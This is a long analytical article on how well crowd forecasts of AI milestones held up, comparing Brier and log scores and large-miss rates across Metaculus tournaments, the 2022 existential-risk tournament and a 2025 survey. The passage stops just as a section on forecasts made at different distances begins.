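# Which features of AI-progress forecasting questions predicted large crowd errors

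## How crowds forecast AI milestones and how their errors are scored

Since 2016, groups of people have predicted milestones in artificial intelligence on forecasting platforms, in prediction markets and in surveys. They predict, for example, the year a system will win a contest or the best score on a test by a given date. In 2021, forecasters in a contest on the platform Hypermind expected the best AI system to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, but the best system solved 50.3%.

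The same forecasters missed the result on a video-recognition test by only 2.3 percentage points. Many crowd forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes to see which features of a question went with the largest errors: what it measured, how far ahead it looked, how clear its rules were, who answered it and how. This differs from the more familiar dispute over whether crowds expect AI to move too slowly or too fast, because a feature could go with large errors in both directions.

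### Where the forecasts come from

A crowd forecast is the combined forecast of many people, usually a median, a weighted average or a market price. Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. Most of its questions offer no prize money, but some of its tournaments do. The *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament offered $50,000 in prizes between December 2020 and May 2023.

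In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, 100 if an event happens, so a price of 67 implies a probability of 67%. Hypermind uses play money and shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders (Hypermind, 2026). Manifold also uses play money, which users can't convert into cash, according to its *FAQ*. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest markets, use real money.

Other forecasts come from one-off exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through a newsletter and posts on X. Expert surveys instead seek out researchers. Levermore (2023) scored a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers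 when AI would be able to do dozens of specific tasks.

### What a question asks for

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* sorted 259 AI questions into yes/no, numeric and date questions, and nearly all questions in the record take one of these forms.

A yes/no question asks for the probability that something will happen by a deadline. Epoch AI's survey included one on whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025. The median forecast was 60%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. A numeric question asks for a value on a set date. The same survey asked for the best score at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a benchmark built from professional hacking competitions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. A date question asks when an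 event will occur, for example when someone will announce the first general AI system.

On numeric and date questions, Metaculus has each forecaster draw a probability distribution, which they can build by combining up to four bell curves. Surveys tend to collect less detail. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave either the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, or the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

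Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide its outcome. The decision is called the resolution. If nobody can apply the criteria, the question is annulled and closes without an outcome. Another question in Epoch AI's survey, about the risk of AI persuading people, was annulled when OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date that decides the outcome. It depends on which forecast an analyst picks, because crowds revise their forecasts while a question is open. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used the crowd forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Other analysts have used the last forecast before closing or an average over the whole period. This choice can affect whether a question looks well or badly forecast.

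### Three ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses the example of a forecaster who gives 0.92 to an event that happens and 0.34 to one that doesn't. The squared gaps are 0.0064 and 0.1156, so the average score is 0.061. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

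The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. The same move barely changes the Brier score.

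| Probability given to "yes" | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

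For a numeric or date question, the log score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that occurred. If the permitted answers run from 0 to 100, a flat curve over the whole range has height 1 on Metaculus' scale and scores 0. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over a quarter of the range has a curve of height 4 there, and scores about 1.39 if the outcome lands inside that quarter and about −4.6 if it lands outside. Metaculus sets this floor of −4.6 by adding a thin layer of probability everywhere. The score also depends on the range chosen by the question's author. If the permitted answers had run from 0 to 200, the same successful forecast would have scored about 0.7 more.

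The outcome percentile is the share of the crowd's probability that lay below the value that occurred. If a crowd puts 70% of its probability on scores under 60, and the score turns out to be 60, the outcome percentile is 70. One person's forecast can be scored the same way. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked his predictions from the year before. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, a little below what he had expected, and the result on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, fell at his 66th.

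If a crowd is well calibrated, outcomes across many questions should spread evenly over the percentiles of its forecasts, with a tenth below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th. Some percentiles must be reversed before they can be compared, because an early date on a date question means fast progress, and a lower number is better on a few benchmarks. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reversed the percentiles for those benchmarks so that a high percentile always meant that AI had moved faster than the crowd expected.

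### Why raw Brier scores mislead

On some questions every forecaster gets a high Brier score, so the type of question with the highest average score is not necessarily the one that was forecast worst.

Suppose an event has probability q, given what anyone could have known at the time, and a forecaster says p. The score is (1−p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1−q. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the average is (p−q)² + q(1−q). The first term is the forecaster's error. The second comes from the event's uncertainty, and skill cannot reduce it. A calibrated forecaster, for whom p equals q, therefore still expects a score of p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Someone who says 80% about events that happen 90% of the time averages 0.10, which is much better than the 0.25 of someone who says 50% about events that happen half the time, even though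 only the 80% forecast is miscalibrated.

Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus relied on this point when critics described the site's yes/no forecasts on AI, which had a Brier score of 0.207 over 64 questions, as near chance. They replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than that on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score alone therefore can't show whether the crowd forecast well or badly, and the three did not claim that the crowd was perfectly calibrated.

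Levermore's score for the 2016 survey, over 32 milestones, was 0.21. The two scores are almost equal, but researchers and Metaculus users answered different questions, so the scores don't show that the two groups forecast equally well. Levermore's more informative comparison used altered forecasts for the same questions. If the researchers had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, their score would have been 0.29. Shuffling their dates at random among the milestones gave a score of 0.31.

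Rare events can also make uninformed forecasts score well. If a tenth of the questions of some type resolve "yes", a person who always says 10% will average a score of 0.09 while knowing nothing about any particular question. *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives the general rule that always predicting the base rate q earns a score of q(1−q). In the 2022 tournament, a simple algorithm that assumed no change beat individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur.

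The scoring formula also varies. Hypermind adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so the 0.249 it reports for its two-outcome markets is about 0.125 on the scale used here.

One fix is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for forecasting systems, does this. The adjustment helps rank forecasters who answered different questions, but it doesn't help compare types of question because it removes the differences that need explaining.

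### Size, direction and overconfidence

People often say that a crowd "got AI wrong" without saying in what sense.

The size of an error is the gap between the forecast and the result on one question. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs (88% against a result of 80.9%). Two questions are too few to show whether the forecasters tended to predict too high or too low.

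Forecasts are systematically biased if outcomes consistently fall on the same side of them across many questions, even if each gap is small. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, warns against reading a high overprediction score as systematic bias. It recommends plotting the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. Bias usually gives the chart a triangular shape, while forecasts that are too narrow give it a U shape, with outcomes concentrated at both ends.

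That U indicates overconfidence, which means claiming more certainty than the record supports. Overconfidence depends on how large a miss is relative to the width of the crowd's distribution, so a crowd can miss by 3 points and be badly overconfident, or miss by 20 and not be overconfident at all. For yes/no questions, Prieto tested overconfidence with log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 100%. If events that a crowd puts at 90% happen only 75% of the time, their true log-odds are half what the crowd implied, so the crowd is overconfident by a factor of 2. On 23 yes/no questions from an early Metaculus series, Prieto estimated a factor of 0.48, which may indicate underconfidence, although the margin of error just reached 1, the value for good calibration.

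A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. Each morning, one correctly gives a 100% or 0% chance of rain, while the other always gives 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

### Large misses

The large miss is the measure best suited to comparing questions. A numeric or date question has a large miss when the outcome falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the crowd's forecast. A yes/no question has one when the crowd gave less than 10% probability to what happened.

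In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, so it counts as a large miss for both groups. On the MATH benchmark, superforecasters gave the result that occurred a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%, which counts as a large miss only for the superforecasters.

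Counting large misses allows errors in percentage points, dollars and years to be compared, because a miss depends only on how unlikely the crowd considered the outcome. The count also has a known baseline, since a calibrated crowd should have large misses on 20% of numeric and date questions, 10% in each tail. If the crowd has large misses on 40% of questions of some type, its forecasts on them were worse than its stated uncertainty implied, however hard the questions were.

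For yes/no questions, the rate of large misses has to be compared with the probabilities the crowd gave, never directly with the 20% for numeric questions. A crowd that says 50% can't have a large miss, and one that says 5% should have one about 5% of the time. The measure also has a sharp cutoff, so an outcome at 9% counts as a large miss and one at 11% does not. It doesn't penalize a crowd whose distribution was too wide to be useful, and it requires the whole distribution, while many surveys publish only a median.

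A crowd can make large errors without consistently erring in one direction. Prieto found no evidence that the crowd leaned towards faster or slower progress across all the tournament's questions. But when the crowd expected too much, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes should have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

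### What it takes to predict an error

A feature is useful for predicting error if someone could have known it when the question was written and if large misses are more common across many questions that have it.

The timing condition rules out some real correlations. Prieto cites an earlier analysis in which Metaculus did worse on AI questions that drew more updates. But the number of updates isn't known when a question opens, and a surprising run of news could cause both the updates and the error. A question's subject, its deadline and the current score on a benchmark are all known at the start. Picking out the worst forecasts afterwards and looking for what they share is risky for a similar reason. In a discussion of the Metaculus analysis, a co-author observed that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numeric and date questions about AI, but even a perfectly calibrated crowd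 will look overconfident on the questions it did worst on.

A single large miss, such as the one on MATH, proves very little, because calibrated crowds also have large misses. Misses can also be correlated. One new model can raise scores on several benchmarks in the same week, and a crowd that didn't foresee the model will miss on all of them. Metaculus may give closely correlated questions less weight when it ranks tournament entrants. Most counts of AI forecasting errors don't make this correction, so a pattern that appears to rest on dozens of questions may reflect only a few surprises.

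## What kinds of AI question went wrong, and in which direction

Most of the evidence on which quantities crowds forecast badly comes from four sets of resolved questions: Metaculus' AI questions as a whole, the site's *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament, the 2022 tournament on existential risk and a survey about 2025. The *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament allows the closest comparison between quantities. Its crowd made large errors about as often on benchmark scores as on paper counts and computing hardware, but it tended to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate the other quantities.

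### AI questions across Metaculus

The 2021 review of Metaculus' 259 AI questions based its conclusions on 64 that had resolved: 41 yes/no questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline, 16 numeric questions and 7 date questions. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of a count that low would have been 2.5%. The reviewer still called this weak evidence that the crowd expected too much, because one slow period in AI could have made many questions resolve "no".

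Results on the numeric questions were evenly split, with eight indicating faster progress than the crowd expected and eight indicating slower progress. But only two of the 16 fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with the eight expected if it were calibrated. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would have about a 0.2% chance of two or fewer. Those two questions were both about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which the reviewer thought was easy to extrapolate.

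The dispute over whether Metaculus's yes/no forecasts were near chance began in March 2023, when an analyst reported a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions. Metaculus replied with a score of 0.207. Both scores are averages over the time each question was open, and they differ because they cover different questions. The analyst used only the label "artificial intelligence", which had 33 resolved yes/no questions in the analyst's data. Metaculus combined that label with three others, which gave 64 questions with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. If the 33 were among the 64, the remaining questions must have averaged about 0.18, so the choice of labels alone could make the same crowd look near chance or fairly good.

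Either figure is well above 0.126, the crowd's score on all yes/no questions on the site. The gap could arise because the outcomes of AI questions are more uncertain. A calibrated forecaster who says 15% every time averages about 0.13, and one who says 29% every time averages about 0.21. The 2021 review supports this explanation. The crowd scored 0.2027 on the review's yes/no questions, close to the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities had been exactly right, even though it expected too many developments to happen.

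Scores also vary between sets of AI questions. Metaculus ran an earlier contest from December 2018 to December 2019 with AI Index, a project that collects data on AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the crowd's average Brier score there was 0.146. Many of the 100 questions were still open at that point, though, and questions that settle within a year may be easier than the rest.

Metaculus scored its 88 numeric questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which converts a numeric forecast into a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible value (will the result be at or below 40, at or below 41, and so on), and averages their Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, which is 44% better than the 0.172 of a flat distribution. On yes/no questions, the crowd scored only 17% better than a constant forecast of 50%. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better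 on numeric questions. The comparison is loose, because a flat distribution is easy to beat when the question writer has chosen a wide range.

Metaculus also computes the Metaculus Prediction, a second combined forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes. It beat the ordinary crowd forecast on yes/no questions, scoring 0.182, but did slightly worse on numeric ones, scoring 0.103. That fits the 2021 finding that the crowd's numeric distributions were already too narrow, since this adjustment would narrow them further.

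None of these averages separates questions by subject. Metaculus scored all the questions under its AI labels together, whether they were about AI capabilities, export bans, company strategies or the popularity of research fields.

### Opposite errors in the AI Progress tournament

Prieto did separate them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, had commissioned the questions for *Forecasting AI Progress*, and Prieto analyzed the 69 of 111 that had resolved by June 2023. All 69 asked for a number. They covered four types of quantity:

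- the best scores on benchmarks, mostly in image recognition and language
- computing hardware, such as the performance of graphics chips per dollar or the combined speed of the world's top 500 supercomputers
- the number of papers that researchers would post in a given field
- economic indicators, such as the share prices of technology companies.

Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction at the moment each question closed to new forecasts, between four months and two years before the outcome.

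Across all 69 questions, the crowd did not lean towards predicting fast or slow progress. The table groups Prieto's questions by type and counts the large misses. A high percentile means the quantity moved faster than the crowd expected.

| Type of quantity | Questions | Average outcome percentile | Above the 90th | Below the 10th | Share with a large miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 | 8 | 3 | 34% |
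| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 24 | 0 | 3 | 30% |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 0 | 6 | 35% |
| All | 69 | 44 | 8 | 14 | 32% |

A calibrated crowd would have had large misses on 20% of the questions, so this crowd was overconfident. The rate of large misses hardly differed between question types. With only ten questions on hardware and ten on the economy, a single result shifts the rate for either type by ten percentage points, so the gap between 20% and 35% could easily be chance.

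The direction of the crowd's large misses varied by type of question. On hardware, papers and the economy, all 11 large misses came from results below the 10th percentile of the crowd's forecast. On benchmarks, the three low results are largely an artifact of how percentiles are calculated. Two were scores on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and one was on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database commands. Each result was the lowest value the question allowed. Forecasts could put no probability below that value, so the result's percentile was zero however good the forecast was. The crowd's log scores on all three questions were far above the tournament's average. Without them, the crowd had large misses on 8 of 29 benchmark questions (28%), and all eight results were higher than expected.

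There was therefore no overall lean because two opposite leans cancelled out. Prieto found a statistically significant difference between benchmarks and each of the other types, with some doubt about the economic indicators. The data contain an excess of very low results, but a milder one than Prieto described. Fourteen results fell below the 10th percentile and 24 between the 10th and the 50th, compared with about 8 and 30 for a calibrated crowd.

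#### The worst forecasts

These questions had the lowest log scores in the tournament. Two tie for tenth place.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics-chip performance per dollar, June 2021 | 62.9 | 40.8 | Slower |
| Graphics-chip performance per dollar, January 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 | Slower |
| COCO (finding objects in images), June 2021 | 57.4 | 58.7 | Faster |
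| COCO, January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 | Faster |
| PASCAL-Context (labeling regions of images), February 2023 | 63.6 | 68.9 | Faster |
| miniImageNet (classifying images from one example), February 2023 | 89.9 | 86.1 | Slower |
| PASCAL-Context, June 2021 | 59.0 | 60.5 | Faster |
| ImageNet (classifying images), January 2022 | 86.9 | 88.3 | Faster |
| One Billion Word (predicting text; lower is better), January 2022 | 21.5 | 20.3 | Faster |
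| Price of IGM, a fund of technology shares, February 2023 | $461 | $281 | Slower |
| Alphabet's market value, February 2023 | $1.84 trillion | $1.05 trillion | Slower |

The benchmark errors are tiny compared with the others. On COCO in June 2021, the crowd was wrong by 1.3 points. It scored badly because it had put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, in effect betting confidently that nobody would improve on the existing record. A better system appeared about a month after the question closed. Prieto saw the same pattern on PASCAL-Context, where forecasters seemed to settle on the current record as time passed without news, although several years of results pointed to further gains. On an index of image-classification scores, the crowd's early forecast was close to the eventual result, but the crowd lowered it as months went by without a new record.

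Forecasters overestimated growth on questions about hardware and the economy. The January 2022 forecast of graphics chips' performance per dollar was nearly three times the actual figure. The chips had become much more expensive, which Prieto attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters also expected Alphabet's value to grow by about 12% a year from an already high level, but share prices slumped in 2022.

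Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest misses, and judged that they weren't cases where a new result had arrived the day before the deadline. But some of the questions clearly share a cause. The two on graphics chips reflect the same price spike, and the two on technology shares reflect the same market slump. The tournament's 22 large misses therefore represent far fewer separate surprises.

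#### Why paper counts switched from easy to hard

Questions about paper counts had the highest rate of large misses in the tournament, although they had supplied the only two numeric successes in the 2021 review. All six of these misses were among the nine questions on three big fields: computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The crowd had no large misses on the other eight questions, which covered narrower topics such as AI safety and learning from few examples.

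Even in the big fields, the crowd's forecasts for the first half of 2021 were only somewhat high, but those for the whole of 2021 were 14–19% too high and those for the two years to February 2023 were 20–23% too high. Prieto noted that the language-processing count grew weakly in 2021 compared with earlier years, while the crowd had expected exponential growth to continue. So this kind of quantity was easy to forecast until its trend changed. The six misses again reflect a single event, a slowdown in the growth of large fields.

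#### How much weight the tournament can bear

Despite the prize money, the crowd's average log score in the tournament was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. In an earlier Metaculus series on AI, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 over 11 numeric questions. Prieto suggested the tournament's questions may have been harder or may have attracted less careful work. Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that comparing scores at closing time is somewhat unfair, because many of these questions closed more than a year before their outcome, which is unusual for the site. Averages over different sets of questions also aren't strictly comparable, because log scores depend on the range of permitted answers.

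About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution, which is better than it sounds because even a perfect forecast can lose to a flat one. Mühlbacher gave the example of forecasting the sum of two dice. A perfect forecast gives more probability than a flat forecast to the totals from 5 to 9 and less to the rest, so it beats the flat forecast on only two rolls out of three.

Mühlbacher also asked whether the leans in opposite directions were a real bias or a statistical artifact that would vanish with new questions. The sample can't settle this, because the benchmark questions cover the same few tests on several dates. Later forecasts offer a better check. Prieto questioned whether the other quantities measure AI progress at all. The top 500 supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines.

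### The 2022 tournament: benchmarks again beat the forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked participants 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI.

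The institute highlighted four AI outcomes: the Mathematical Olympiad and the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
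| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the first three as the probabilities each group gave to the "achieved outcomes". For a benchmark score, this most naturally means the chance of a result at least that high. If so, the superforecasters had large misses on three of the four outcomes and the experts on one, all because AI did better than they expected. The four outcomes are not independent, because two concern mathematics and progress in the same family of language models drove the scores on the three benchmarks.

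The same people made the opposite error about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. A general distrust of technological progress would not explain both errors. The forecasters underestimated software's test scores and overestimated how quickly companies would build expensive equipment, which resembles the split between benchmarks and hardware on Metaculus.

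### The 2025 survey: twice the expected revenue

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, ran its survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models, one on AI companies' revenue and one on public concern (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). All asked about the end of 2025, and respondents could skip any of them.

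Epoch AI reports that 73% of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. The group wasn't representative of the public or of AI researchers, and people with these views should have been among the least likely to underestimate AI.

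The median forecast for revenue was far too low, unlike the forecasts for most of the benchmarks, where Cybench was the clear exception. Forecasters predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

Some respondents may have taken the question to mean revenue over the whole year, which would be lower for a growing company, but this confusion probably explains little of the error. Epoch AI checked the respondents' 33 written explanations and found that nine explicitly referred to annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. The survey also showed respondents an outdated starting figure, but most of the error was in the growth rate. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, while it actually grew about 4.8-fold.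 Even tripling from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

Another revenue forecast was more accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario for the near future of AI published in April 2025, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion for the end of that year. The actual figure was about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That forecast covered one company and came several months after the survey, when more of the year's growth was visible.

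By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave answers that Gallup classed as computers or advancing technology. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6%. The forecast was more than three times the result, a larger proportional error than the one on revenue, but the gap was only 1.4 percentage points. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought. Some of those who answered above 5% expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public.

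The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved "yes", and a fourth, on persuasion, was annulled. The average Brier score over the three is 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, but none is a large miss. Nearly two-thirds of the error comes from the weapons question, which Binksmith and colleagues had also expected to annul. Without it, the average would be 0.14. Three questions, one of them resolved in doubtful circumstances, are too little evidence to tell whether risk ratings are easy or hard to forecast.

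Epoch AI found that forecasters on the weapons question had doubted that models could help people without expertise. Many had also argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. They may have been right about that, but helping people with only basic training was enough to raise the rating.

#### How often the respondents' ranges held

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

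| Question | Ranges given | Share that contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Annualized revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

On the benchmark questions, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the right share. On revenue and public concern together, 65% did. This is some evidence that people are overconfident about AI's effects on the world but not about benchmarks, though it is weaker than the hundreds of ranges suggest, because everyone who answered a question faced the same result. If AI companies had only tripled their revenue, many more of the 111 ranges would have contained the result, even with identical forecasts. The table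 covers only seven outcomes, and the ranges for Cybench, a benchmark, did worse than those for public concern.

Also, these ranges come from individuals, while the tournament percentiles come from a combined forecast. When overconfident individuals disagree, their combined distribution can still be wide enough, so the 65% can't be compared with the tournament's rate of large misses.

### Forecasts that have not yet resolved

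The next survey in the series, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, closed on January 25, 2026. Its subjects include benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion again, along with how much AI speeds up people's work. The results will show whether forecasters repeat the 2025 errors on revenue and public concern once they know about them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a larger source of evidence, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, runs this test.

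The record stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for December of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour below the other two. This suggests another underestimate of a benchmark, though whether it counts as a large miss depends on how wide the panelists' distributions were.

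### Why the type of quantity predicts direction better than size

Different crowds have underestimated AI benchmark scores. Scores beat the forecasts in the AI Progress tournament and on the highlighted questions of the 2022 tournament. This bias had nearly disappeared in the 2025 survey, where four of the five results came in above the median forecast, but two of those four were very close to it. The respondents' unusually high expectations of AI may explain the improvement, as may their having seen earlier forecasts fail.

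No equally simple rule covers the other questions. After the AI Progress tournament, Prieto suggested that AI might advance surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but he also listed several reasons to doubt this. Public concern in 2025 fits his suggestion, but revenue contradicts it, since companies earned nearly twice what a very optimistic crowd had expected.

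Epoch AI instead attributes the survey's weaker results outside benchmarks to forecasters having less good data to extrapolate from. That is plausible for revenue, where private companies' figures reach the public in scattered reports. But it doesn't explain the results for paper counts, which had years of public data and still produced six large misses, or for public concern, on which Gallup publishes a figure every month.

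The large errors all involved an assumption about the trend. Forecasters assumed that benchmark records would stand for longer than they did, that paper counts and share prices would keep growing as before, and that AI companies' revenue would no more than triple. A question's type gives some idea of which assumption people will make. Whether that assumption fails depends on events such as a chip shortage or a year of extraordinary sales, which nobody could have predicted from the question when it was written.

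One rule that could be drawn from the AI Progress tournament in 2023 is to raise the crowd's forecasts on benchmarks and lower them on everything else. Applied modestly to the 2025 survey, this rule would have moved the median closer to the result on Cybench, OSWorld and public concern, but further from it on SWE-bench Verified and on revenue, where the survey made its most striking error.

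## How far ahead the forecast looked

There is little evidence in the AI record that forecasts looking further ahead produced more large misses. Errors measured in years or percentages do tend to grow with distance, but a sensible forecaster also gives a wider range for a more distant date, so a longer horizon need not make large misses more common.

### The test in the AI Progress tournament

Prieto tested whether the crowd's log scores varied with the horizon, counted from when each question closed, by fitting a straight line to the scores on the tournament's 69 resolved questions. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002. The interval was the same after Prieto allowed for the type of quantity.

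How narrow that interval is depends on the unit of time. The spread of the scores suggests that Prieto measured horizons in days. If so, an extra year could raise or lower the log score by up to 0.73, which is more than the crowd's average score in the tournament. A crowd that spreads its probability over a range twice as wide loses ln 2, or 0.69, when the outcome falls inside the range. The regression therefore can't rule out that forecasts became half as precise with each extra year.

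The tournament's questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, but the most distant ones had not resolved. Prieto could therefore only compare horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years.

The tournament's 11 worst forecasts fit the regression. Three were for June 2021, four for January 2022 and four for February 2023.

### How a deadline changes the Brier score

For yes/no questions, a longer horizon can change the average score even if forecasters are equally skilled at every horizon. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens (a constant hazard), and an even chance of happening within ten years. The chance that it has happened after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10). The table gives the average Brier score of a forecaster who always gives this probability.

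| Years until the deadline | Chance that the event has happened | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 40 | 94% | 0.06 |

The score gets worse up to ten years and then improves, even though the forecaster is perfect throughout. Comparing raw Brier scores at one and five years would make foresight appear to fade quickly. Levermore pointed to several collections of forecasts on other subjects that allow comparisons across horizons, but had found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

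### The 2016 survey of researchers

Surveys of AI researchers cover a much longer period than the tournament did. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, ran the 2016 survey that Levermore scored, and 352 people replied. In that survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year.

Levermore checked the median answers in February 2023, about six and a half years later. He allowed one year for a lab to build each system, so he used the chances the researchers had given for five and a half years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been publicly met, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied about 9. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

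Levermore used a rough method to calculate the researchers' Brier score of 0.21. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although they would presumably have given a higher number. He also calculated that their score would have been 0.25 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.2 times as long.

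His data also show how the forecasts did at different distances.

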